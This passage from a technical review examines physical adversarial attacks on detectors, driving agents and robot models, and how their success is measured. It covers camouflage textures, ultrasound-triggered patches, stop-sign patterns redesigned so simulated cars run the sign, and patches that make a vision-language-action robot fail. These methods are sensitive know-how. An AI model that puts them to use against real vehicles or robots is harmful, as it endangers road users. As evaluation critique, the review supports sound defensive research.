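If M is recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, it falls from 0.70 to 0.35 and the ASR is 50%. A researcher could also count only the 70 frames in which the detector found the normal car. Suppose the detector finds the camouflaged car in 7 of the 30 frames where it missed the normal one. It still misses the car in the other 23, so the remaining 42 of the 65 misses must come from the 70 frames, which gives a rate of 60%. The same test can therefore give a result of 65%, 35 points, 50% or 60%, depending on the measure.

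None of these figures shows whether the design of the pattern mattered. If a car covered in random noise goes undetected in 55 frames, the optimised pattern does only 10 points better than random noise.

Mean average precision (mAP) also accounts for false detections. For each class of object, a program ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and works down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) as recall rises. It averages precision over the recall levels, then averages the results over the classes. The score therefore falls when a detector misses a car or reports one that isn't there. Lian and colleagues prefer average recall for attacks that hide objects, because 1 minus recall is the share of objects missed.

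The choice of M can change how an attack ranks in a survey. The ACTIVE camouflage has a reported ASR of 72% against the ATSS detector if M is mAP, and 47% if M is recall.

### A best run is not a success rate

In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) measured success differently on edited images and on the road. Their patch is meant to stay harmless until an attacker directs ultrasound at the victim's camera. The sound disturbs the motion sensor used to steady the picture, so the picture blurs in a predictable direction and the blurred patch fools the detector.

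The team ran what they call the simulation by pasting patches into photographs and computing the blur. They counted a trial as a success only if the detector made the intended mistake with the blur and gave the correct answer without it. Patches meant to hide an object succeeded in 88.4% of trials, and patches meant to create a false one succeeded in 91.9%.

On the road, a small autonomous vehicle drove towards a printed patch at 5 km/h, from about 15 metres away to 1 or 2 metres, while a phone recorded about 300 frames. The score was the success rate in the best run of n consecutive frames:

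F(n) = maxⱼ (number of successes in frames j + 1 to j + n) / n.

With n = 150, the averages over three detectors were 100% for hiding and 86.4% for creating. The individual results for Faster R-CNN show how misleading a comparison would be:

| Attack on Faster R-CNN | Pasted patch, all trials | Printed patch, best 150 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 79.4% | 100.0% |
| Create a false object | 91.0% | 64.0% |

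Hiding an object seems to be easier on the road than in simulation, and creating one seems to be harder, but neither difference measures a sim-to-real gap. If a hiding attack failed in the first 150 frames of a drive and worked in the last 150, as the vehicle came close, its best 150-frame run would score 100% although it succeeded in only half the drive. A best run of 64% means 96 successes in 150 frames, so the success rate over a 300-frame clip could be anywhere from 32% to 64%.

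The road score also doesn't reflect whether the patch stays harmless without the sound, which Zhu and colleagues measured separately. It is probably based on very little driving. The percentages in the main road test all correspond to whole numbers of frames out of 50, 100 or 150, as they would if each came from a single clip. By contrast, the team used 2,000 photographs to test the detectors with pasted patches.

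The length of the run also affects the score. The patch that scored 64% over 150 frames scored 90% over 100 and 100% over 50. At 15 km/h, the fastest speed in the experiments, the vehicle covers the same distance in roughly 100 frames, which is too few for a 150-frame run. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower scores at this speed to the smaller number of frames. A long unbroken failure may well matter more to a driving system than scattered failures, but testing that requires having the detector's output control a vehicle. To compare the pasted and printed patches, the team would have needed to score both by the same rule, such as the share of all frames within 10 metres.

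The experiment includes good controls for the sound. Blur without a patch hid the stop sign in only 3.3% of the best run, and a patch without the sound did so in 0.6% on average. But it doesn't test the blur with an ordinary sticker of the same size. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the hiding patch works on so many detectors because it damages the sign's recognisable features, and a plain sticker in the same place might do some of the same damage.

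### Many attacks on one grid

Test conditions on real roads rarely match, even within one paper. Lian and colleagues point to published comparisons in which the camera angle and shadows differ between attacks. In their benchmark, they tested every attack under the same 7,200 conditions, changing only the pattern. They also rendered unaltered objects and objects with random noise.

The full benchmark comprises 8,256 evaluations. It runs 48 detectors on 24 sets of images, once over the whole grid and six more times on smaller sets that each vary one factor. It also runs them on four sets of traffic signs.

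Attacks on vehicles reduced the average recall of some detectors by as much as half, while attacks on people reduced it by less than 20%. ACTIVE exceeded an attack success rate of 70% against some detectors, and no other vehicle attack reached 20%. YOLO-series detectors, EfficientNet and RTMDet were the most resistant, but a high score on unaltered objects did not guarantee resistance.

Some ASRs were negative, meaning that the detector scored higher on altered objects than on unaltered ones. YOLOv5's recall was 0.975 for unaltered vehicles and 0.985 for vehicles with CAMOU's camouflage, an ASR of about −1%. A difference that small may be due to chance. Lian and colleagues also report negative ASRs for attacks on people, and suggest that a conspicuous pattern can make the wearer easier to detect.

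The benchmark team thinks attacks on people did worse because most use flat patches, which lose their effect when the camera moves to the side. Covering only the front of the body, the patches performed so poorly that the team extended them over the whole surface, so the benchmark doesn't test them exactly as their designers intended.

Many attacks also did worse than in the papers that introduced them. Lian and colleagues attribute this to newer detectors and harder conditions. To test the second explanation, they removed rain, snow, fog, night scenes and long distances from a test with YOLOv7, and the attacks became noticeably more effective. An original paper that used only close, daylight views could therefore accurately report a much higher success rate for the same pattern.

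The random-noise images deserve more attention than the paper gives them. These are the recall scores for vehicles, with the relative drop in brackets:

| Detector | Unaltered | Random noise | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.846 | 0.479 (43%) | 0.268 (68%) |
| DETR | 0.746 | 0.328 (56%) | 0.232 (69%) |
| DINO | 0.975 | 0.895 (8%) | 0.883 (9%) |
| YOLOv8 | 0.975 | 0.919 (6%) | 0.903 (7%) |

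ACTIVE has nearly the same attack success rate against Faster R-CNN and DETR, but random noise alone accounts for much more of that rate against DETR. Against Faster R-CNN, five of the eight designed patterns lowered recall less than random noise did. A paper that compared any of those five only with normal paint would report a successful attack.

### One hundred configurations out of 5,400

In July 2026, Phute and colleagues published tests with moving cameras and a wider choice of objects. Their system, *ALLUDE*, offers ten objects, nine combinations of weather and light, five camera paths, three detectors and four attack algorithms, which combine into 5,400 configurations. They used Latin hypercube sampling to choose 100 of these, with each object appearing ten times.

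For each configuration, the program designed a new texture and measured the detector's mAP for that object in Unreal Engine. Each colour value, on a scale of 0–255, could differ from the original by at most 128. The attack counted as successful if the mAP fell below 0.5.

In 14 configurations, the detector gave the unaltered object a score of 0. Phute and colleagues excluded these and counted 40 successes in the remaining 86, or 46.5%. Counting every missed object as a success would have given a rate of 54%. The score fell by at least 0.10 in 62 of the 86. With only 86 tests, chance alone could move the success rate by about ten points in either direction.

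The exclusion rule is incomplete because it removes only objects that scored exactly 0. If an unaltered bench scored 0.3 in heavy rain, it would stay in the sample and count as a successful attack even if the texture had no effect.

| Object | Successes | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 8 of 8 | 2 |
| Bus | 8 of 10 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 5 of 8 | 2 |
| Motorcycle | 5 of 8 | 2 |
| Bench | 2 of 4 | 6 |
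| Car | 4 of 8 | 2 |
| Parking meter | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| Stop sign | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 1 of 10 | 0 |
| Fire hydrant | 0 of 10 | 0 |

To separate the factors, the team fitted a logistic regression, a model of how each factor changes the odds of success. They then removed one factor at a time and measured how much worse the model fitted. The p-value is the probability of seeing at least as large an effect if the factor made no difference:

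| Factor removed | Loss of fit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 22% | 0.002 |
| Camera path | 10% | 0.020 |
| Weather | 4% | 0.84 |
| Attack algorithm | 2% | 0.51 |
| Detector | under 1% | 0.75 |

Only the object and the camera path had a statistically significant effect. The model estimates 26 coefficients from only 86 results, so these p-values are best treated as approximate.

#### What the object and the path stand for

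Each object appeared in only one scene. The traffic light was always at the same junction and the hydrant always on the same small-town pavement, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the object from that of its surroundings. The attack also could change less of the surface on some objects, because it was limited to the pedestrian's clothes and the face of the stop sign.

Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise people and hydrants mainly by their outlines, which paint can't alter, and rely more on texture for buses, traffic lights and stop signs. The stop sign fits this explanation badly, since attacks on it succeeded only three times in ten. Attacks on pedestrians failed nine times out of ten even though the texture followed the folds of the clothing, which casts some doubt on flat patches as the reason people were harder to hide in the earlier benchmark.

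Success rates by camera path were 78% for a fixed camera looking down at the object, 65% for a close orbit, 45% for a wide orbit, 41% for a fixed camera in front and 20% for a flyover. The paper concludes that attacks get harder as the path becomes more complex. The flyover result fits this conclusion, but the result for the fixed camera in front does not, since attacks succeeded more often on both orbits. Distance and height probably matter as well as movement. The close orbit stayed within about 10 metres of the object, while the wide one was 20 to 30 metres away.

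#### Why the detector seemed not to matter

The success rates were 56% for Faster R-CNN, 48% for DETR and 38% for YOLOv11. With about 29 tests per detector, even an 18-point difference can arise by chance, so the lack of significance doesn't show that the three are equally robust. The result also doesn't really conflict with the large differences that Lian and colleagues found. They tested finished patterns, mostly on detectors that the patterns weren't designed to attack, whereas *ALLUDE* designed a new texture against each detector.

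The four attack algorithms also did about equally well, including one that takes a single step and one that takes 20. The optimisation started from random noise, and this experiment did not include a test of the noise alone. If the noise alone hid many objects, further steps would add little and the algorithms would get similar results. Other explanations are possible, but without that control we can't tell how many of the 40 successes came from the optimisation.

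### Why weather seemed not to matter

Phute and colleagues scored each texture in the weather they had designed it for. Suppose one texture works only in fog and another only in sunshine. Under this method both would succeed and weather would appear to have no effect, even though a car painted with either would become visible when the weather changed.

The result therefore applies to an attacker who can make a new texture for each kind of weather. The evidence is weak even for that attacker, because each kind of weather had fewer than ten scored tests on average. Excluding the 14 configurations also removed cases in which bad weather alone may have made the detector fail. The paper acknowledges that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of weather.

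Another doubt is that *ALLUDE* may have optimised its textures for rain and fog on images that showed neither. It appears to have used Mitsuba's images for the optimisation, and Phute and colleagues write that Mitsuba doesn't support complex weather.

### Six fixed textures on one car

In a second experiment, Phute and colleagues put six textures on CARLA's Audi e-tron and tested them with DETR, keeping each texture the same across conditions. Two were controls, normal paint and random noise. Three were the published camouflages CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA, whose designers had targeted other detectors. They optimised the sixth against DETR, using a fixed, raised camera at noon in clear weather, with no effective limit on the colours.

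The scores are mAP, so 0.00 is a complete success for the attack. The first nine rows use the raised camera, and the last four vary the path at noon in clear weather:

| Condition | Normal | Random | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
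| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed frontal camera | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
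| Flyover | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Close orbit | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Wide orbit | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

The paper emphasises that its optimised texture reduced the score to 0.00 in every kind of weather. But with random noise, the score was also 0.00 at night and in heavy fog, and 0.10 or less at dusk and in medium and heavy rain. In those five conditions, almost any strange paint might have hidden the car from DETR.

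A score of 1.00 for normal paint doesn't rule this out, because it shows that DETR found the car but not how confident it was. In the dark, a small disturbance may have been enough to make DETR miss it. In tests by Lian and colleagues, noise had a large effect on DETR in CARLA, which makes this more plausible.

The optimised texture did worse with moving cameras. In the flyover, random noise scored 0.64 and the optimised texture 0.78, and since a lower score means a stronger attack, the noise was stronger. Noise was also stronger in the close orbit, and the two were equally weak in the wide orbit.

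The best evidence that a texture's design mattered comes from clear noon and light and medium fog, where random noise had no effect but RAUCA and the optimised texture hid the car completely. RAUCA also did at least as well as noise in all 13 conditions, although it was designed to attack YOLOv3. CAMOU did worse than noise on average, both over the nine kinds of weather and over the four other camera paths.

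These scores are less decisive than they look. A fixed camera pointed at a parked car produces 48 nearly identical frames, so the detector tends to find the car in all of them or none, and a score of 0.00 is closer to one observation than to 48. The nine weather tests also favoured the optimised texture because they used the same camera position as its design. The paper's text describes that camera as frontal, but its results table lists the raised one, which agrees better with the scores. When the camera moved to the front, the score rose from 0.00 to 0.33.

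Neither *ALLUDE* nor the benchmark by Lian and colleagues includes a physical object. A score of 0.00 at night describes DETR's response to a dark street rendered in Unreal Engine, and no one printed the texture to see whether a camera would record anything similar.

### Controls for a simulated test

The easiest control is to render the unaltered object in every frame of the test. This shows where the detector was already failing and lets the researcher report the attack gain. *ALLUDE* excluded only the conditions in which the detector never finds the object, which leaves too many partial failures in the count.

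A test also needs several random textures that cover the same surface under the same limit on colour changes, because one sample of noise might score quite differently from another in the flyover. A stricter comparison would cut the adversarial texture into tiles and shuffle them, which keeps its colours and most of its fine detail but destroys the arrangement. If the shuffled texture works equally well, the optimisation has found little more than a colour scheme that the detector handles badly.

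Once the texture is finished, the researcher should test it unchanged in weather and from camera positions not used to design it. Reporting each condition separately, with the same frames and definition of success for every texture, lets readers weight the conditions themselves and see how each one affected the average.

In the *ALLUDE* flyover, the optimised texture scored 0.78, normal paint 0.89 and the random texture 0.64. The optimised texture therefore lowered the score by 0.11 relative to normal paint, half the drop of 0.22 calculated by assuming that the detector would otherwise be perfect. The random texture lowered the score further, so these results give no reason to credit the optimisation.

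## When the misled model controls a vehicle or a robot

A driving system combines detections from many frames with readings from other sensors before it brakes or steers, and its actions change what the camera records next. A closed-loop test includes these effects, which scoring a detector on separate frames leaves out. In one closed-loop study, a pattern that hid a stop sign in 71% of frames never made the car run the sign, but another that hid it in 62% of frames made the car run it in every run at one speed.

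### Why a missed detection need not cause a crash

Most driving systems pass detections to a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object across successive frames. The tracker usually adds an object only after several consecutive detections and removes it only after several consecutive misses. If the detector misses a sign in two or three frames, the tracker still keeps the sign in its list of objects.

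Data from other sensors can contradict the camera model's prediction. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, still registers the body of a pedestrian whose shirt misleads the model. Lidar helps less with a stop sign, because distance readings give little information about what is printed on it. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, may also reject a prediction that conflicts with the planned route.

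The timing of the misses matters as well. A car travelling at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. If an attack hides a stop sign only when the car is further away than d, the car can still stop once the sign reappears. If it hides the sign only at closer range, the car should already be braking.

### One cycle of a closed-loop test

Suppose a simulated car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and the test runs 20 cycles a second. Each cycle has six steps:

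1. The game engine renders the view from the car's camera.
2. The detector returns its boxes.
3. The tracker compares them with the objects from earlier frames.
4. The planner chooses a path and a target speed.
5. A controller turns these into throttle, brake and steering commands. Many systems use a PID controller, which bases each correction on the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.
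6. The physics engine moves the car and everything around it forward by a twentieth of a second.

Finally, the physics engine finds where the tyres touch the road and calculates the forces there. To slow a 1,500 kg car at the 6 m/s² set by the controller, the tyres have to supply 1,500 × 6 = 9,000 newtons. Friction limits this force to the car's weight (14,700 newtons) times a coefficient that depends on the tyres and the road. On a dry road with a coefficient of 0.8, the limit is 11,760 newtons, so the car slows at the full 6 m/s². Its speed falls from 13.4 to 13.1 m/s during the time step, and it moves about 0.66 metres.

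On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the tyres supply at most 5,880 newtons of braking force. The car slows at only 3.9 m/s², and its stopping distance grows from 15 to 23 metres.

The engine renders the next image from the car's new position. If the detector misses the sign and the car doesn't brake, the engine renders every later image from closer to the sign than if the car had braked. In the tests with fixed camera paths described earlier, the detector's errors had no effect on later images.

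### A stop sign that disappears for 30 frames

Suppose the same car can detect an ordinary stop sign from 40 metres, and the sign stands at the stop line. The car holds its speed until it has to brake, 15 metres from the line. It travels 0.67 metres between frames. Its tracker adds an object after four detections in a row and removes it after six misses in a row.

One patch hides the sign from the detector for about 30 frames, as the car approaches from 40 metres to 20 metres away. The detector then finds the sign, and the tracker adds it at 18 metres, so the car stops in time.

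Another patch hides the sign between 35 and 15 metres, also for about 30 frames. The tracker adds the sign early in the approach but removes it after six misses. The detector finds the sign again at 15 metres, and the tracker restores it at 13 metres. The car overshoots the line by 2 metres.

Both patches hide the sign in half of the roughly 60 frames of the approach, so they have the same attack success rate (ASR). Small changes to the rest of the system also change the outcome:

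| System | Hidden from 40 to 20 m | Hidden from 35 to 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Stops in time | Overshoots by 2 m |
| Tracker keeps objects for 40 misses | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| Brakes respond 0.3 seconds late | Overshoots by 1 m | Overshoots by 6 m |
| Wet road | Overshoots by 5 m | Overshoots by 10 m |

### Published stop-sign attacks in a complete driving system

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks could make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs with the adversarial patterns and filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They divided these distances into nine ranges and measured how often each detector found the sign in at least 400 frames per range.

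The team then ran the driving part of the test in SVL, a driving simulator, without rendering the adversarial signs. SVL supplied the sign's true position, and a program randomly dropped detections at the rate measured on the real road. If a detector had missed the printed sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the program dropped 60% of detections at that distance. A standard tracker, a planner from the open-source driving system Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot then drove the car.

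The detector's errors therefore come from real signs and a real camera, and only the driving is simulated. This avoids most of the rendering errors discussed in earlier sections.

The tests covered five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The car never crossed the stop line, although the strongest attack, RP2 against YOLOv2, had an average attack success rate of 71.2%. The attacks worked mainly at long range. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and YOLOv3 detected one of the patterned signs in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If misses at that rate are independent, the chance of six misses in six frames is less than one in a million.

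The 71.2% also overstates the pattern's effect. It is a plain average over the nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 couldn't find an ordinary stop sign in any frame beyond 20 metres. The same average for the ordinary sign is 66.4%, so the pattern added less than 5 percentage points. An attack called FTE raised YOLOv5's miss rate from 26.0% to 41.0%. The attacks do succeed more against the detector than against the car, but part of that gap comes from counting frames in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign too.

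#### Redesigning the patterns for the approach

Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacks sample distances. Earlier attacks used expectation over transformation (EOT) with every size of sign, measured in pixels, equally likely. A sign's width in the image is

s = fL / D,

where L is its real width, D is its distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the sign is 30 pixels wide at 40 metres, it is 60 pixels wide at 20 metres and 120 at 10 metres. At a steady speed, the car spends twice as long between 40 and 20 metres as between 20 and 10, although the sign passes through only half as many pixel sizes. Each size in the first stretch therefore appears in four times as many frames. In general, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², and the new attack samples sizes in that proportion.

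The new attack also ignores distances at which success is useless to the attacker. It uses only the range between the car's braking distance and the furthest point at which the detector can find an ordinary sign. The share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose sharply:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
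| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The attack needed an extra term favouring smooth patterns to get the 10% result. The two changes together gave an average violation rate of about 70%, compared with about 20% for the new size distribution alone and 28% for the restricted range alone.

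The redesigned FTE pattern had an overall ASR of 62.3% against YOLOv5, lower than the original RP2 pattern's 71.2%. Yet it caused a violation in every run at 35 mph. The detectors and speeds differ, so the patterns can't be compared directly, but the results do show that an ASR averaged over distance is a poor guide to whether a car will stop.

The paper omits speeds at which the car also ran an ordinary sign. These apparently include 30 and 35 mph with YOLOv2, which conflicts with the paper's earlier results, where the car always stopped for an ordinary sign.

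#### How far the finding extends

The simulation dropped each detection independently, but real misses tend to come in runs because successive frames look almost the same. Independent drops therefore make six misses in a row too rare when the attack is weak, and four detections in a row too rare when it is strong. For example, YOLOv5 found the redesigned sign in 6.6% of frames between 20 and 25 metres. At that rate, four detections in a row are very unlikely if they occur at random, but the tracker could add the sign if they came in a cluster. Both errors probably exaggerate the difference between the original and redesigned patterns.

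The original patterns also caused more violations when the car braked more gently. At 35 mph and a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², the original FTE pattern caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. The car then needs 36 metres to stop, so it has to detect the sign at long range, where the pattern worked best. These tests had no control with an ordinary sign. YOLOv5 found an ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres, so some of the violations might have happened without an attack.

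In a separate experiment with pedestrians, a previously published adversarial T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of runs, and redesigning it raised this to about 82%. The results don't include a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so the number of collisions caused by the shirt is unknown. They do rule out a general claim that earlier physical attacks have no effect on driving. Wang and colleagues say the effect on real autonomous vehicles remains unclear.

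### Stopping and steering driving agents

A driving agent can also be a single learned model that turns camera images directly into a path or commands, with a few hand-written rules around it. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three such agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in which agents drive set routes in CARLA. They left each agent's code and settings unchanged, except when they disabled some rules to find out why an attack had failed.

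The agents were TCP, NEAT and Rails. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, a short list of positions where the car should go next, and PID controllers turn these into commands. Rails predicts the commands directly. The attackers knew the weights of each agent's model but not the rest of its code.

They had two aims, to stop the car and to steer it out of its lane. For an agent that predicts waypoints, the stopping attack minimises

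A = Σᵢ (xᵢ² + yᵢ²),

where (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the position of waypoint i relative to the car. If all the waypoints lie close to the car, the agent is planning to go almost nowhere. The steering attack instead pushes the predicted path towards a chosen speed and angle.

To design a patch, the team drove the agent through the chosen place five to eight times and recorded its camera images. A program then inserted trial patches into these images with the correct perspective and adjusted the patches using the model's gradients. For the final test, CARLA's texture-streaming function loaded the finished patch onto an object during the simulation, which is much quicker than building a separate copy of CARLA for each pattern.

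CARLA's daylight washed out the patch's colours, so the researchers used the "Unlit" setting, which stops the scene's lighting from affecting the patch. A printed patch might be less effective.

The team reported failures to complete the route and departures from the lane, rather than numerical driving scores:

| Agent | Stop the car | Steer it out of the lane | Steer with the agent's rules disabled |
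|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| NEAT | Succeeded | Failed | Failed |
| Rails | Succeeded | Not reported | Not reported |

Random noise did not stop the car driven by TCP, and neither did a patch designed without varying its colours and sharpness. The patch designed with these variations stopped it in all three trials. The stopping attack therefore worked on more than one agent, but a single patch may not, because the team designed a new one for each agent. They also tested the stopping attack only on the one stretch of road they had used for the design.

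A closed loop probably makes it easier for a patch to stop a car. Once the car halts in front of the patch, the camera keeps recording almost the same image, and the model keeps predicting that the car should stay still. A patch that turns the car lacks this advantage because the view changes as soon as the car moves sideways.

#### Rules that overruled the model

The steering patches fooled the models. On a straight road, TCP's predicted path bent to the left, but the steering command stayed normal. If the predicted waypoints lead too far away from the next satellite-navigation target, TCP and NEAT steer towards the target instead.

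Wong and colleagues tested whether a better patch could succeed by replacing the predicted direction with a constant left turn. The car stayed in its lane until they also disabled the rules. With an actual patch, disabling the rules was enough to make the car leave its lane under TCP but not under NEAT, probably because NEAT's PID controller smoothed out the smaller error that the patch caused.

The navigation rule applies only to large errors, so a patch that bends the path slightly might get past it. The team reports that the rule makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the CARLA town they used. The three agents' models rely on cameras to perceive the road. Several later agents in the competition combine cameras with lidar, which these experiments didn't cover.

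### Two pedestrians with half a pattern each

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) measured both what a driving agent reported and what its car did. They wanted pedestrians' shirts to make the agent stop for a stop sign that wasn't there. They altered a picture of a red camellia, which has roughly the colour and shape of a stop sign, until the detector YOLOv5 reported a stop sign. On separate test images, the altered flower succeeded 32.57% of the time, compared with 0.66% for the plain flower.

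The agent was Simlingo, which uses a language model to interpret camera images and describe them in text. The team chose it because it was the only one of 27 available agents that reliably stopped for stop signs. At a junction in CARLA, they replaced the stop sign with one or two pedestrians.

The car stopped when the pattern appeared on an ordinary sign pole. The pattern was too small to work on one pedestrian's shirt, but it worked when the team enlarged the pedestrian to an unrealistic size. The team then split the pattern between two pedestrians, one slightly behind the other, so that the halves lined up in the camera's view. In some runs the pedestrians stood still, and in others they walked beside the road at the car's speed.

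Each condition had ten runs. The counts of stop signs and pedestrians are averages per run from Simlingo's text output:

| Condition | Stop signs reported | Pedestrians reported | Runs with a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, still, altered flower | 18.2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| One pedestrian, moving, altered flower | 11.4 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Two pedestrians, still, altered flower | 25.8 | 8.3 | 0 |
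| Two pedestrians, moving, altered flower | 22.3 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Two pedestrians, moving, plain flower | 23.0 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Two pedestrians, moving, ordinary shirts | 13.0 | 4.6 | 1 |

The still pair produced more reports of a stop sign than the moving pair, but never stopped the car. The researchers suggest that the moving pair stayed in view longer and repeatedly slowed the car before the junction, so another report was enough to stop it. The timing of the errors and the car's speed when they occurred mattered more than the number of errors.

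The paper's main measure of Simlingo's errors is the number of stop signs it reported divided by the number of pedestrians it reported. For the moving pair with the altered flower, the ratio is 13.93. However, the ratio can be high without any attack. It is 15 with no pedestrians at the junction, because Simlingo often reported a stop sign there anyway and reported almost no pedestrians.

The results are stronger evidence that movement helps the attack than that the altered pattern does. By Fisher's exact test, if two conditions were equally effective, a difference as large as five stops against none would occur about 3% of the time. The figure is about 65% for five stops against three with the plain flower, and about 14% for five against one with ordinary shirts. The altered pattern may have added little to the flower's resemblance to a stop sign, despite its large advantage against YOLOv5.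 The attack also requires pedestrians to match the car's speed exactly, which is easy to program in CARLA but hard for two people on a pavement.

### Connecting CARLA to a real vehicle

All the driving in these experiments was simulated. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetAdv*, present a testing platform that can send commands from CARLA to physical vehicles. These range from small laboratory robots to commercial cars such as the Tesla Model 3. The platform has three layers:

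- The top layer gives researchers a common set of commands for choosing an attack, a driving model and a test.
- The middle layer runs CARLA, including the scenario, the vehicle controls and the simulated sensors.
- The bottom layer passes control commands to the physical vehicle in a reproduction of the scene.

The platform supports three stages of testing. The first uses only software, the second adds physical hardware such as a driving cockpit, and the third uses a complete vehicle. Human drivers can take over, and the system records how often they do, along with their eye movements and brain activity.

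Even when a real car responds, the traffic, weather and other road users in CARLA are simulated. The adversarial textures that MetAdv draws on vehicles are simulated too. MetAdv combines a differentiable renderer with CARLA's background to produce them, as in the vehicle camouflage method described earlier. The paper doesn't specify whether the driving model receives images from CARLA or from a real camera during a vehicle test. If it receives CARLA's images, the test measures the car's real brakes and steering but provides no evidence that a painted pattern would fool the model through a real camera.

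Wang and colleagues did the reverse, combining a real camera with a simulated car. A full physical test needs a real camera and a real car. MetAdv could make it easier to build up to such a test, but the paper only describes the platform and reports no attack results.

### Patches that make a robot arm fail

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Its errors build up in a closed loop, because after a small mistake in one movement, the robot's arm starts the next movement from a different place.

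In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used one such model, OpenVLA, to design a patch covering about 5% of the image, then tested it on other models without using their internals. The attack changes how the model represents the image internally, draws its attention to the patch and makes the patch's representation conflict with the instruction.

The main tests used LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks for a robot arm. Each average covers 400 attempts, and the scores are the share of tasks that the robot completed:

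| Model under attack | No patch | Patch designed on simulated images | Patch designed on real-robot images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft | 97.00% | 43.50% | 61.50% |
| π0 | 92.00% | 86.00% | 83.50% |

The attempts in the last column, which the paper labels "physical", also took place in LIBERO. Only the images used to design the patch came from real robots. The results therefore show that the attack carried over well to models closely related to OpenVLA and only slightly to π0, which has a different design and training data.

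A control with random noise suggests the design of the patch mattered. On OpenVLA itself, noise reduced the average success rate from 76.5% to 71.7%, while the designed patches reduced it to below 3%. But the attack pastes the patch onto the camera image as a flat overlay, so the patch would cover the robot's arm even when the arm passed in front of it.

The researchers also tried the attack on a real robot, in three qualitative trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects. The robot failed all three, with the patch in different positions. Even if each attempt had an even chance of success, three failures would happen one time in eight. The trials also didn't include an ordinary printed sheet as a control. The trials show that the attack can work on a physical robot but give no useful estimate of how often.

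Lu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker results under the "physical" label. First, real scenes have more clutter, noise, blur and distortion than simulated ones. Second, a real robot smooths its movements and has some mechanical tolerance, which can compensate for a bad decision. The first explanation fits the results, since a patch designed on cluttered real images may work poorly on LIBERO's cleaner ones. The second can't explain the numbers in the table, because those tests used no real robot.

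### Objects that slip out of a robot's grip

An object's shape can also make a robot fail, without fooling a camera. *AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) deforms everyday objects so that a grasp that works on the original fails on the altered version. The attack depends on the contact between the fingers and the object, which a renderer doesn't calculate.

A fingertip pressing with a force N holds an object only if friction can resist the sideways force, up to a limit of μN, and the twist, up to a limit of γN, where μ and γ depend on the materials. Suppose two fingers each press with 20 newtons on a can that weighs 3.4 newtons, and μ is 0.6. Friction can support 2 × 0.6 × 20 = 24 newtons, so the can won't slide straight down.

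The can may still rotate. Suppose its centre of mass lies 2 centimetres to one side of the line between the fingers. Gravity twists it with a torque of 3.4 × 0.02 = 0.068 newton-metres. If γ is 0.002 metres and each finger presses with 20 newtons, the two fingers can resist 2 × 0.002 × 20 = 0.08 newton-metres, and the can stays level. If a change in shape moves the centre of mass another centimetre away, the torque rises to 0.102 newton-metres and the can starts to turn in the grip. To hold it level, the robot would need to press with at least 25.5 newtons, up from 17 before the change.

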